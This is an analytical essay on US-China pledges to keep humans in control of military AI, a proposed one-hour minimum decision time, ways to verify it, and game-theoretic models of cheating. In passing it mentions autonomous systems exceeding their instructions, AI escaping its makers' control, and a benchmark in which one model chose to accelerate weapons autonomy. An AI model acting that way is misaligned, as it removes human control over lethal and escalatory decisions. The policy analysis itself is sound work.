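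In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" is the most demanding word because it extends the pledge beyond the leader's order to the warnings and assessments that come before it. In May 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to make a similar statement.

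China made a narrower pledge that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this line from the White House summary, and China's account of the meeting also included the commitment. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described it as a big victory for Biden, since China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. But the pledge does not mention "informing" the decision, so it does not cover warning systems.

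Russia has joined neither statement. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and India and Pakistan each assign it to a command authority under the prime minister. These rules specify who decides, but not what role software may play. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

North Korea's position is the most worrying. A 2022 law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. This probably means that officers would carry out a prepared plan, but the wording would also allow a computer to launch the strike on its own.

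### The REAIM summits

General pledges about military AI have lost support. The main forum is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the first summit's call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states backed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. The blueprint repeated the 2022 language on nuclear weapons, including the word "informing". Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower wording on nuclear weapons in Lima.

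At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. This time the United States didn't sign either. Some delegates blamed strained relations between Washington and Europe, so the fall in signatures may not mean that governments had changed their minds about human control. China didn't sign, but its delegate promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at the summit, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. By July the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was calling for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare, as Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*.

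Governments also use similar words for quite different policies. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). But in a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China classed such weapons as unacceptable only if they were impossible to stop once started. The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control", and has argued in the same talks that a person can exercise judgment over the use of force without controlling the weapon manually. Russia wants each state to decide for itself what human control requires.

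### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The November 2026 understanding, unlike the 2024 one, extends beyond nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is thinner. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later rephrased the point as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

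Beijing's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is different. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own remark, not as a point the two leaders agreed on, and does not mention military decisions.

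Foreign minister Wang Yi briefed reporters the same day. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the briefing, he said one sentence about the Trump meeting, which concerned strategic stability, and did not mention military AI. He said much more about the "Peace Declaration" that Trump, Xi and Putin had issued together.

Xi's remark in Shenzhen was also not new. Lonergan notes that the Chinese summary of Xi's September visit to Washington already said AI must stay under human control. In October Wang told American visitors much the same about the technology's development, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Yet the list of eight agreed points that China published after the September visit includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel but no promise about military AI. The Chinese wording may partly concern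 AI systems escaping their makers' control, which is a different danger from commanders handing decisions to software.

Bessent may still be right. Leaders sometimes agree on things that one of them would rather not publicise, and China had already accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. But unless Beijing confirms the understanding, or the two governments publish a text, it is best treated as one side's account of a conversation. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to publish an agreed sentence.

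### What "control", "involved" and "major" leave open

The 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control rules out only a launch that no person ordered. A president who approved a nuclear strike one second after software recommended it would still have kept the promise.

Requiring a human to be "involved" is an even weaker standard. An officer who studies and approves each target is involved, but so is one who only sets the software's search area. Bessent's third version requires human involvement only when an operation is launched. The order to begin the Iran campaign on 28 February would have met that standard for all 13,000 targets that US forces went on to hit, even if software had picked and approved every one.

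The understanding's scope depends on what counts as "major." Bessent's first version applies to "any military decisions," but the other two apply only to major ones, and he didn't say what makes a decision major. If A's drones sink a patrol boat, A may well consider it minor even if B does not. A flash war would probably begin with small exchanges like this. Each might fall below the threshold, so the understanding might not require human control until the escalation was well under way.

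The two languages add another problem. Both governments' statements use "control", but only Bessent used "involved". American and Chinese experts have already run into this difficulty in unofficial talks that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. According to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, each team wrote its own glossary to show the other exactly what it meant by its terms.

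### Adding a time to the sentence

Bessent's third version is the easiest to turn into a rule, because it is already a prohibition.

| Bessent's words | What they leave open | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "major military operation" | How large it must be | Any strike on the other state's territory |
| "launched" | Whether later strikes need a human | Each strike, including later ones |
| "a human being" | Whether that person can say no | An official with authority to refuse |
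| "involved" | What the person does, and for how long | Has had the recommendation and the evidence for one hour |

With an exception for an attack already under way, the sentence might read: "Neither state will carry out a strike on the other's territory that an AI system has recommended until one hour after an official with authority to refuse has received the recommendation and the evidence for it, unless the other state's weapons are already in flight."

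With a minimum decision time, approving an action after one second would break the agreement. An official who left the file unopened for 59 minutes would still comply, but could no longer claim there was too little time to read it.

Washington would probably object that some targets, such as truck-mounted missile launchers, disappear within an hour. It would also have to explain to Japan and the Philippines why the rule protected American territory but not theirs. The administration's general attitude toward limits on AI is another obstacle. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging AI safeguards at the September summit and Trump as resisting curbs.

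Taiwan would be the hardest issue for Beijing. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would reject any text that treated an attack there as an attack on another state. The draft above avoids this problem by omitting Taiwan, which many in Washington would consider a serious gap. China also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it might suspect that a rule about AI recommendations would lead to demands to inspect its software.

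Beijing may object less to the hour itself. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University on why Chinese officials leave hotline calls unanswered. She thinks the leadership may need days to agree on a response. A government that decides this slowly gives up little by promising to wait an hour. But Freeman was discussing messages, and Chinese forces carrying out a plan the leadership had already approved could move much faster.

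The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons would need a different clause, since a president facing incoming missiles has only about seven minutes to decide. The two governments could limit the hour's wait to cases in which neither had detected an attack. This would not restrict China beyond its stated policy, which is never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States keeps the option of using them first, partly to reassure its allies, and might see the clause as a step towards giving that option up.

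### The case for going further

In July 2026 more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, officials and religious leaders met in Rome and adopted a declaration that calls for longer decision times and a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, supports these aims but expects a treaty to take years. It points out that the 2024 US-China statement never defined how human control should work in practice. It proposes that, at a minimum, leaders must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and keep "the authority and time to disregard" it.

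The last condition is the strongest argument for a time clause, because a leader can accept a recommendation with one word but needs time to find a reason, and usually an alternative, to reject it. A shortage of time therefore makes leaders more likely to accept the software's recommendation, even if they have full authority to refuse it. The network also suggests that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already meet to discuss risk reduction, draw up a common agenda on human control and on AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

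Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the pledges may address the wrong danger. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech in Washington on 11 September, he said that letting AI launch nuclear weapons may be a smaller risk than software that speeds up decision cycles, shapes what commanders believe and increasingly acts on their behalf. Much of this software would be outside the nuclear forces, in ordinary intelligence and planning systems that feed into a nuclear decision. Shanahan called the 2024 agreement an important starting point and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin turning it into concrete measures.

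Shanahan's list only partly supports a time clause. A longer wait directly slows the decision cycle, but it corrects a false belief only if the official can use the time to consult a source that the software hasn't influenced.

The most detailed proposals come from two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings published their papers together in September 2026 as *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might be unable to tell that nobody had ordered the attack.

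Jiang would forbid AI from autonomously deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the same term to justify different levels of autonomy, as they could with "involved".

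Neither scholar's proposals, as reported, include a minimum time, but Sisson's could fairly easily include one. Attackers usually need weeks or months to get into a well-defended network, so they would rarely lose the target by waiting a day before disrupting it. Defence is harder to delay. Jiang worries that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A day's wait would therefore suit retaliation but not blocking an intruder.

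Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. The two scholars' agreement on nuclear command systems is encouraging, but they wrote separately and did not produce a joint text that diplomats could sign.

### Whether vague pledges are enough

Many diplomats would say that vague pledges are the most rivals can get, and there is some evidence for this. The United States and China both stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, even though it was not legally binding, and getting one sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024 took months of effort. Insisting on specific hours and definitions might have prevented even that sentence.

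Lonergan judges the September 2026 arrangements by a similarly modest standard. She treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and don't restrain either side's AI. By that standard, a loose promise is useful if it gives officials a reason to meet and compare what they mean by "control". The Cold War navies managed for decades with the vague rule that ships must stay "well clear".

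The naval comparison is weaker than it looks, because crews could see each other break the rule. Vague wording may also mislead states. If state A believes "involved" means an officer reviews every strike, and state B believes one order in the morning is enough, A will misjudge how quickly B's forces can act, and may not find out until a crisis.

Another objection is that the nuclear pledge addresses something that was never likely to happen. Few leaders want to let a machine start a nuclear war, a point the AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes in its title. This probably explains why Biden and Xi could agree on the pledge. It still has some value, because governments do consider delegating launch authority when they fear losing their leaders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter and as North Korea's law suggests. But if delegation is unlikely,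 that is a reason to ask for a stronger promise, because the 2024 wording permits the more probable failure, in which a president stays fully in control but approves a bad recommendation too quickly.

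## How compliance with a time rule could be checked

Even a pledge that sets a specific time depends on verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement. Inspectors would have to find out how long officers and software inside a rival's command posts took to make decisions. None of the agreements described so far required this kind of check, and the 1994 promise to detarget nuclear missiles had no checks at all.

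### Why speed is harder to inspect than missiles

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement for AI systems yet.

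The speed of a decision can be a software setting. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A waiting period might be even easier to remove, since a technician would only need to change one number from 3,600 seconds to zero. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, add that a state could update its software after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. Where an officer approves each strike, the officer can press the button sooner without any change to the software.

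Outside observers who see a state's forces respond in two minutes know that they can act that fast, but an hour-long response shows only how long they took that day. Most versions of the rule also exempt responses to an attack already under way, so every party would have good reason to keep a fast mode for defence, and an inspector who found one would not have found a violation.

Checks on a time rule would also come too late to deny a state the benefit of its first violation. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". That was realistic for battleships, which took years to build, but a state that skips a one-hour wait will have gained any advantage before an inspector examines the records. Checks could still establish what happened and perhaps discourage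 a repeat.

States have used relatives of all the main methods, though not, as far as is publicly known, to time a rival's decisions.

| Method | What states have done | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Physical delay | China stored most warheads apart from its missiles for decades, without inspection | Delay circuits that a rival can inspect |
| Sealed decision records | Armed forces record remote-controlled attacks for their own use | Sealing the records and releasing them to inspectors |
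| Observed exercises | European states invite observers under the Vienna Document | Timing decisions during the exercise |
| Exchanged procedures | The same states exchange data on weapons and forces | Exchanging rules on who approves strikes and when |
| Intelligence | The United States and the Soviet Union monitored the 1972 SALT I missile limits by satellite | Working out decision times from reactions |
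| Review after an incident | The US and Soviet navies compared evidence every year | Reviewing how long a decision took |

### Building the delay into the weapon

The most dependable delay is one that software can't cancel, such as storing warheads apart from their missiles. But an inspector who confirms where the warheads are also learns where to strike, and the owner could hide a spare set beside the launcher. Separation works for weapons that a state rarely expects to use, but it would be useless for drones that fly every day.

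For shorter delays, engineers could put a timer between the computer that controls firing and the launcher. Lamberth and Scharre suggest fixing permitted functions in read-only memory or custom chips, which a software update can't alter. Mittelsteadt proposes letting inspectors see only the subsystem that fires the weapon, which he calls a "verification zone", while the operating system and other secret software stay closed. He designed this to check whether an AI could give the firing order, but inspectors could use the same access to confirm that every order passes through the timer. To catch later changes, they could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved code. They could instead attach a sensor that picks up the faint radiation electronics emit as code runs, since a different pattern would suggest that the code had changed.

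Constant monitoring of this kind could also cause problems. Lamberth and Scharre imagine a state improving its software just before a conflict. The change sets off an alert, which other governments take as a sign that the state is breaking the agreement.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) go furthest, describing tamper-resistant chips that could prove to outsiders that a drone needs human approval, or even enforce that requirement. They call the idea "quite speculative" and ask how anyone could stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war comes. A chip that enforced a minimum decision time would face the same problem. Replacing thousands of chips would take time, so the hardware would probably hinder a sudden, improvised attack more than a planned one.

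A timer in the weapon also adds no time for making the decision, because it starts only after the order is given. And because of the exemption for an attack under way, the timer would need an override, which would in effect be a fast mode.

### Sealed records of each decision

Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous option, so they proposed checking each attack afterwards. A recorder at the operator's console would store what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", whose design is public, would compute a short code called a hash from the record. If anyone altered even one bit of the record, the hash would no longer match, and nobody could reconstruct the record from the hash. The box would store the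 hash with the time of the command, and another box on the weapon would store the time of firing.

Inspectors would collect the hashes at regular visits. If they later wanted to examine an attack, the state would hand over the original record, and they would compute its hash to see whether it matched the one they had collected. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects states to hand over a record once it has lost its military value, perhaps months later. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record such attacks routinely.

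The original design shows that a human command came before the shot. A time rule would also need a time stamp for when the recommendation and its evidence reached the official. If the box recorded the recommendation at 14.00, the approval at 15.04 and the launch at 15.06, the state would have met a one-hour minimum.

A state could evade this check without tampering with the box. Suppose A's software recommends striking all 5,000 sites on a list at six every morning. By seven the required hour has passed for all of them, so A can hit any of them at a moment's notice and its records would still show compliance. The parties could close this gap by making recommendations expire, or by restarting the clock when A relies on new evidence. It is harder to stop an officer from reading the recommendation on an unrecorded screen and then claiming to have picked the target personally. The rule covers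 only targets that an AI system recommended, so the strike would seem exempt. The seal proves only that nobody changed the record later, so it would not expose the false claim.

The time stamps in the inspectors' database would show anyone who stole it how many attacks a state had made and when. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes stored beside the time stamps.

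### Exercises and exchanged procedures

Altmann would also require states to accept observers at manoeuvres, as they did under the Vienna Document and the now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. An observer timing decisions in a command post could confirm that the staff know the rule and have practised waiting. This has some value because people tend to do in a crisis what they have rehearsed. But the host chooses the unit and plans the exercise, and can rehearse a faster procedure the following week. The observer would also see how the post is laid out and who really makes the decisions.

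The two European agreements had states exchange photographs of their weapons, along with details such as the gun calibre and unladen weight of tanks. An inspector can compare a tank with its photograph, but has no similar object to compare with a written procedure for approving strikes. A state could also use a secret annex to replace that procedure on the first day of a war.

Exchanging procedures might still be the best first step, because if the two governments honestly disagree about when the clock starts, they would find out at a meeting instead of in a crisis. They could leave out the details that would help an attacker most, which are names, places and backup arrangements.

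### Timing the other side from outside

Some fast decisions may be visible from a distance. Kallenborn suggests in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that sensors could detect drones reacting faster than any person could. Altmann mentions another possible sign, a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. These signs are suited to checking rules measured in seconds. They can't distinguish a wait of 20 minutes from one of an hour, because an outsider doesn't know when the software made its recommendation. A state could also hide its speed by adding a pause whenever it expects to be watched.

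A state that has been attacked can sometimes work out the most time its attacker could have spent on the decision. Say B drives a missile launcher out of a tunnel at 10.00 and A's missile destroys it at 10.25, after a flight of five minutes. A had at most 20 minutes to spot the launcher, assess it and approve the strike, so it cannot have waited an hour after a recommendation based on that sighting. A might answer that its software had recommended, two hours earlier, hitting whatever came out of the tunnel. B can make this calculation only after being attacked, and it cannot make it for a factory that has stood in the same place for 30 years, because it has no starting time.

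Intercepted messages could provide some of the missing evidence. Kallenborn says intelligence agencies may overhear orders and discussions about using autonomous weapons. But if state B learned this way that state A had broken the rule, it might be unwilling to say so, because A would realise that B was listening and change its codes.

### Review after an incident

Investigators can learn a lot about a single event. The British inquiry established that the Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide, but that crew belonged to an ally. Between rivals, investigators may have only the wreckage to examine. Kallenborn notes that a crashed drone can yield flight logs, images and video. If it has no means of receiving commands, it very probably operated autonomously, and if it has no specialised AI chip, it probably couldn't have. But advanced military drones may encrypt their data or destroy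 themselves, and even an intact one would not show how long an officer hundreds of kilometres away had looked at a screen.

The parties could give each other the right to demand the sealed records of a suspicious attack. Governments may be slow to use such a right, because a wrong accusation harms the accuser and the accused rival can easily respond with an accusation of its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to call for a "challenge inspection" of another, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none has ever taken place.

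### What a random audit can find

Suppose A keeps sealed records and inspectors choose 50 of its decisions at random. If 2 percent of all the decisions broke the rule, each one they open has a 98 percent chance of being in order. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 64 percent. Four such audits in a year would raise it to 98 percent. Aarne and Petrie use the same arithmetic for chips: testing one in every 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 that someone has tampered with. For routine carelessness, random checks are quite powerful, provided that the inspectors do the choosing and the list is complete.

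Audits are much less likely to catch violations when they are rare. If only 0.2 percent of decisions broke the rule, an audit of 50 decisions would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, and those few violations might be the strikes that mattered most.

Honest mistakes also complicate the result. If clock faults and confusion caused breaches in 0.5 percent of decisions, 22 percent of such audits would find at least one breach even if nobody cheated. Lamberth and Scharre point out that rules are harder to maintain when states can break them by accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint both sides had shown towards cities collapsed. An agreement on decision times would have to state in advance how many breaches would be treated as accidental.

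None of this arithmetic reaches a mode that A keeps for war. Imagine that A makes 10,000 decisions in peacetime exercises and minor operations and waits the full hour every time, while a sealed order tells its officers to drop the wait when a war begins. The rate of violations in the records is zero, so the chance of finding one is

1 − 1⁵⁰ = 0.

Opening all 10,000 files would give the same answer. A random sample supports conclusions only about the files it is drawn from, and those files don't include wartime decisions, which nobody has made yet.

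Nuclear inspectors have faced an easier version of this problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts that early international safeguards focused on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case the weapons programme came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. A plan to stop observing a minimum decision time could be harder to find than a hidden plant, because it may be only a single page kept in a safe.

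Gubrud and Altmann argue that effective autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing that is difficult to conceal. This probably holds for a swarm that has to fight without operators. It is less convincing for a decision-support system like Maven, because an officer could break a time rule by using the same software without waiting the required time.

### When inspection helps an attacker

More access would solve some of these problems, but states have a good reason to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring reveals cheating. Below some level *τ*₁, the monitored state would find it worthwhile to cheat. But the access that raises *τ* can also reveal weaknesses, and above some level *τ*₂ the monitoring state would do better to exploit them than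 to keep the bargain. If the monitor's own satellites and spies cannot reach *τ*₁, a deal is possible only when

*τ*₁ ≤ *τ*₂.

As a hypothetical example, B may need a 60 percent chance of catching A cheating, but inspections with more than a 40 percent chance would also reveal how to defeat A. No inspection scheme could then satisfy both states. The model implies that without this conflict between detection and security, they could always find a workable level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

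Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how arms inspections could endanger the leader of the inspected state. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, which American officials took as proof that it was hiding weapons.

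According to Coe and Vaynman, this conflict is most severe for things that are small, quick to deploy, spread over many sites, similar to permitted activities and close to other secrets. Command systems seem to have all of these features. An inspector confirming that A waited an hour might learn who can approve a strike, how long the staff take to reach that person, where the command post is, and what happens when a link fails. B could use those facts to plan an attack that cut off A's commanders before they could respond. The risk would be greatest in nuclear command, where a leader who feared such an attack might launch early.

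But B doesn't need most of this information. It only needs to know whether A waited at least an hour, not whether A took 61 minutes or five hours. The INF negotiators made progress when they narrowed the question in a similar way. They dropped the idea of inspections anywhere at any time, and the United States devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles.

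A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it, might do the same for time. With it, A could prove that two sealed time stamps lie at least 60 minutes apart without revealing either stamp. The proof would be only as reliable as the stamps, so it would not expose the six-o'clock list of 5,000 targets.

Even yes-or-no reports on compliance can reveal sensitive information. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers how the United States and China might monitor the training of large AI models. He uses "filterability" to mean the ability to separate proof of compliance from secrets. He warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the pattern of a laboratory's work, especially to someone analysing them years later with better AI. If one state sent the other a proof for each military decision, a sudden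 increase could reveal that an attack was coming. Sending the proofs once a year would reduce that risk but could delay the discovery of violations by up to a year. A neutral body could also hold the records and report only its conclusions, if both governments trusted it.

### Agreements that had little or no verification

A time rule may not need all these checks, since many agreements operate without any. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann mention several bans that states regularly respect without compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers.

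These successes may be hard to repeat with a time rule. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Giving up blinding lasers mattered little to most armies, but speed is very valuable to them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent, because it has no formal verification and the Soviet Union, one of its founding members, secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years.

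Lamberth and Scharre also stress that states at war follow rules mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, which requires each side to be able to detect the other's violations. Everyone could see whether a city had been bombed, but B can't retaliate if it never learns that A skipped the required hour, and it might retaliate by mistake when A had waited.

How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither figure came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Rival states could similarly limit a time rule to what outsiders can observe, such as the interval between a warship's radio warning and its first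 shot.

For decisions made inside a command post, a government would have to consider how much it would lose if the other side cheated. Simon Cleobury, in a paper for the Singapore institute RSIS, considers moratoria on military uses of AI hard to verify and easy to revoke, but useful as a first step. An unverified one-hour wait before a planned strike on a factory seems acceptable on those terms, because it gives A's officers time to notice that a map is outdated whether or not B's officers wait. The unverified de-alerting that Podvig proposed is similar. An unverified one-hour wait before answering an attack would be much riskier, and no inspection method proposed so far would make it safe.

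## Why a state might break the rule, and when it would not

Weak inspection matters only if a state can gain by cheating. That gain depends on what happens when one side acts at once while the other waits. A simple game with invented payoffs helps show when a minimum decision time could last and when it would collapse.

### Cheating in a single round

In each crisis, States A and B separately choose whether to keep the minimum decision time (slow) or secretly ignore it (fast). Higher numbers are better for the state concerned.

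| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is slow** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is slow, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being slow. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being slow. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both being slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trading firms were in the same position when they paid for ever faster cables.

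*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, includes a scenario about limits on autonomous weapons with the same ranking of outcomes. In the role of a defence minister, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits and Grok 4.1 Fast to accelerate. But the scenario gives the ranking as a fact, whereas real governments would have to work out for themselves how much cheating was worth.

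### What repetition changes

Rivals usually meet again. If A cheats once, it gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round. With probability *q*, B finds out and both states act fast in every later round, which gives A 1 point instead of 3 each time.

Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight A gives to the next round compared with this one. The round after that counts for *d*², and so on, so all the later rounds together count for *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). A keeps the rule if its expected loss is at least as large as its gain:

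2*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 2*qd* ≥ 1 − *d*, and therefore

*d* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

The threshold is the same if A plans to cheat in every round until B notices.

| Chance that B finds out (*q*) | Smallest *d* at which A keeps the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |

The weight *d* depends on A's patience and on how likely another round is. If A is perfectly patient and B would catch it cheating one time in ten, A keeps the rule when it thinks another round is at least 83 percent likely. That condition is fairly easy to meet for strikes that commanders plan every week, but hard for a leader who expects to lose power if this crisis goes badly. A always cheats if B can never find out, so even imperfect records and audits are worth having.

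False accusations weaken the agreement too. Suppose that *q* is 0.1 and that B wrongly concludes that A has cheated in 5 percent of the rounds in which A waits. The agreement will then probably collapse eventually, even if A always waits, so A has less to lose by cheating, and the smallest *d* rises from 0.83 to about 0.95.

### When there is no next round

Repetition can't protect the rule if one fast strike decides the war. A then expects no later round in which B could punish it, so *d* is close to 0. Even if B were certain to detect a violation, A would follow the rule only if *d* were at least a third.

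The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this situation in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

In Schelling's version, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. If A sees a probability *P* that B will attack, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* to A and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better only if

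*P* < 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, A holds back as long as it thinks the chance of an attack by B is below 50%. If *h* is above 1, A attacks even if it trusts B completely.

Schelling found that fears of attack don't feed on each other between perfectly rational rivals who know the basic risks. If the basic risk doesn't already give one of them enough reason to attack, A's worry that B worries about A gives neither a reason to attack.

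Fear spirals between rival states when it makes mistakes more likely. A state that fears an attack will set its warning system to react to weaker evidence. It is then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch by mistake, so its rival has more to fear and does the same.

Suppose each state's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 percent plus half of the other's chance. Both chances settle at 4 percent, because 4 = 2 + 0.5 × 4. If each state instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 percent. Software that responds automatically to a rival's alert level could raise the fraction each state adds, and a compulsory wait should lower it.

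Schelling saw that both states could gain by agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive, but that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. They would be agreeing partly on "how long one will wait to be 'sure'", which neither can observe in the other. And if a breach leads to all-out war, he wrote, "recriminations and damage suits are out of the question". More than sixty years later, a minimum decision time for nuclear use has both problems.

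### When a rival gains less by cheating than by waiting

A small change in the payoffs makes the agreement much easier to keep. If a fast state facing a slow one gets 2.5 instead of 4, A prefers mutual restraint, which is worth 3, to cheating successfully. A would then choose to be fast only if it feared that B would.

Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will comply. Being slow is worth 3*p* to A, and being fast is worth 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*). Being slow is at least as good when

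3*p* ≥ 1 + 1.5*p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

Mutual restraint is stable if each state thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to comply. Mutual haste is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to act fast gets 1 by acting fast and 0 by waiting. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Trust makes no difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because being fast is worth 1 point more however likely B is to comply. In the assurance game, raising *p*, the probability that B complies, from 60 to 70 percent can change the outcome. Exchanging procedures or testing a hotline every hour could raise *p* that much, even if neither ever detected a violation.

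### How much speed is worth

What a state actually gains from a fast strike determines which game it is in. The Pentagon wrote in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "speed wins", a line quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, but the passage is about how quickly the armed forces learn and adopt AI. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, published by the US National Defense University, Annett predicts that differences in decision-making ability, including speed, will be decisive. The evidence from actual wars is less clear than these forecasts.

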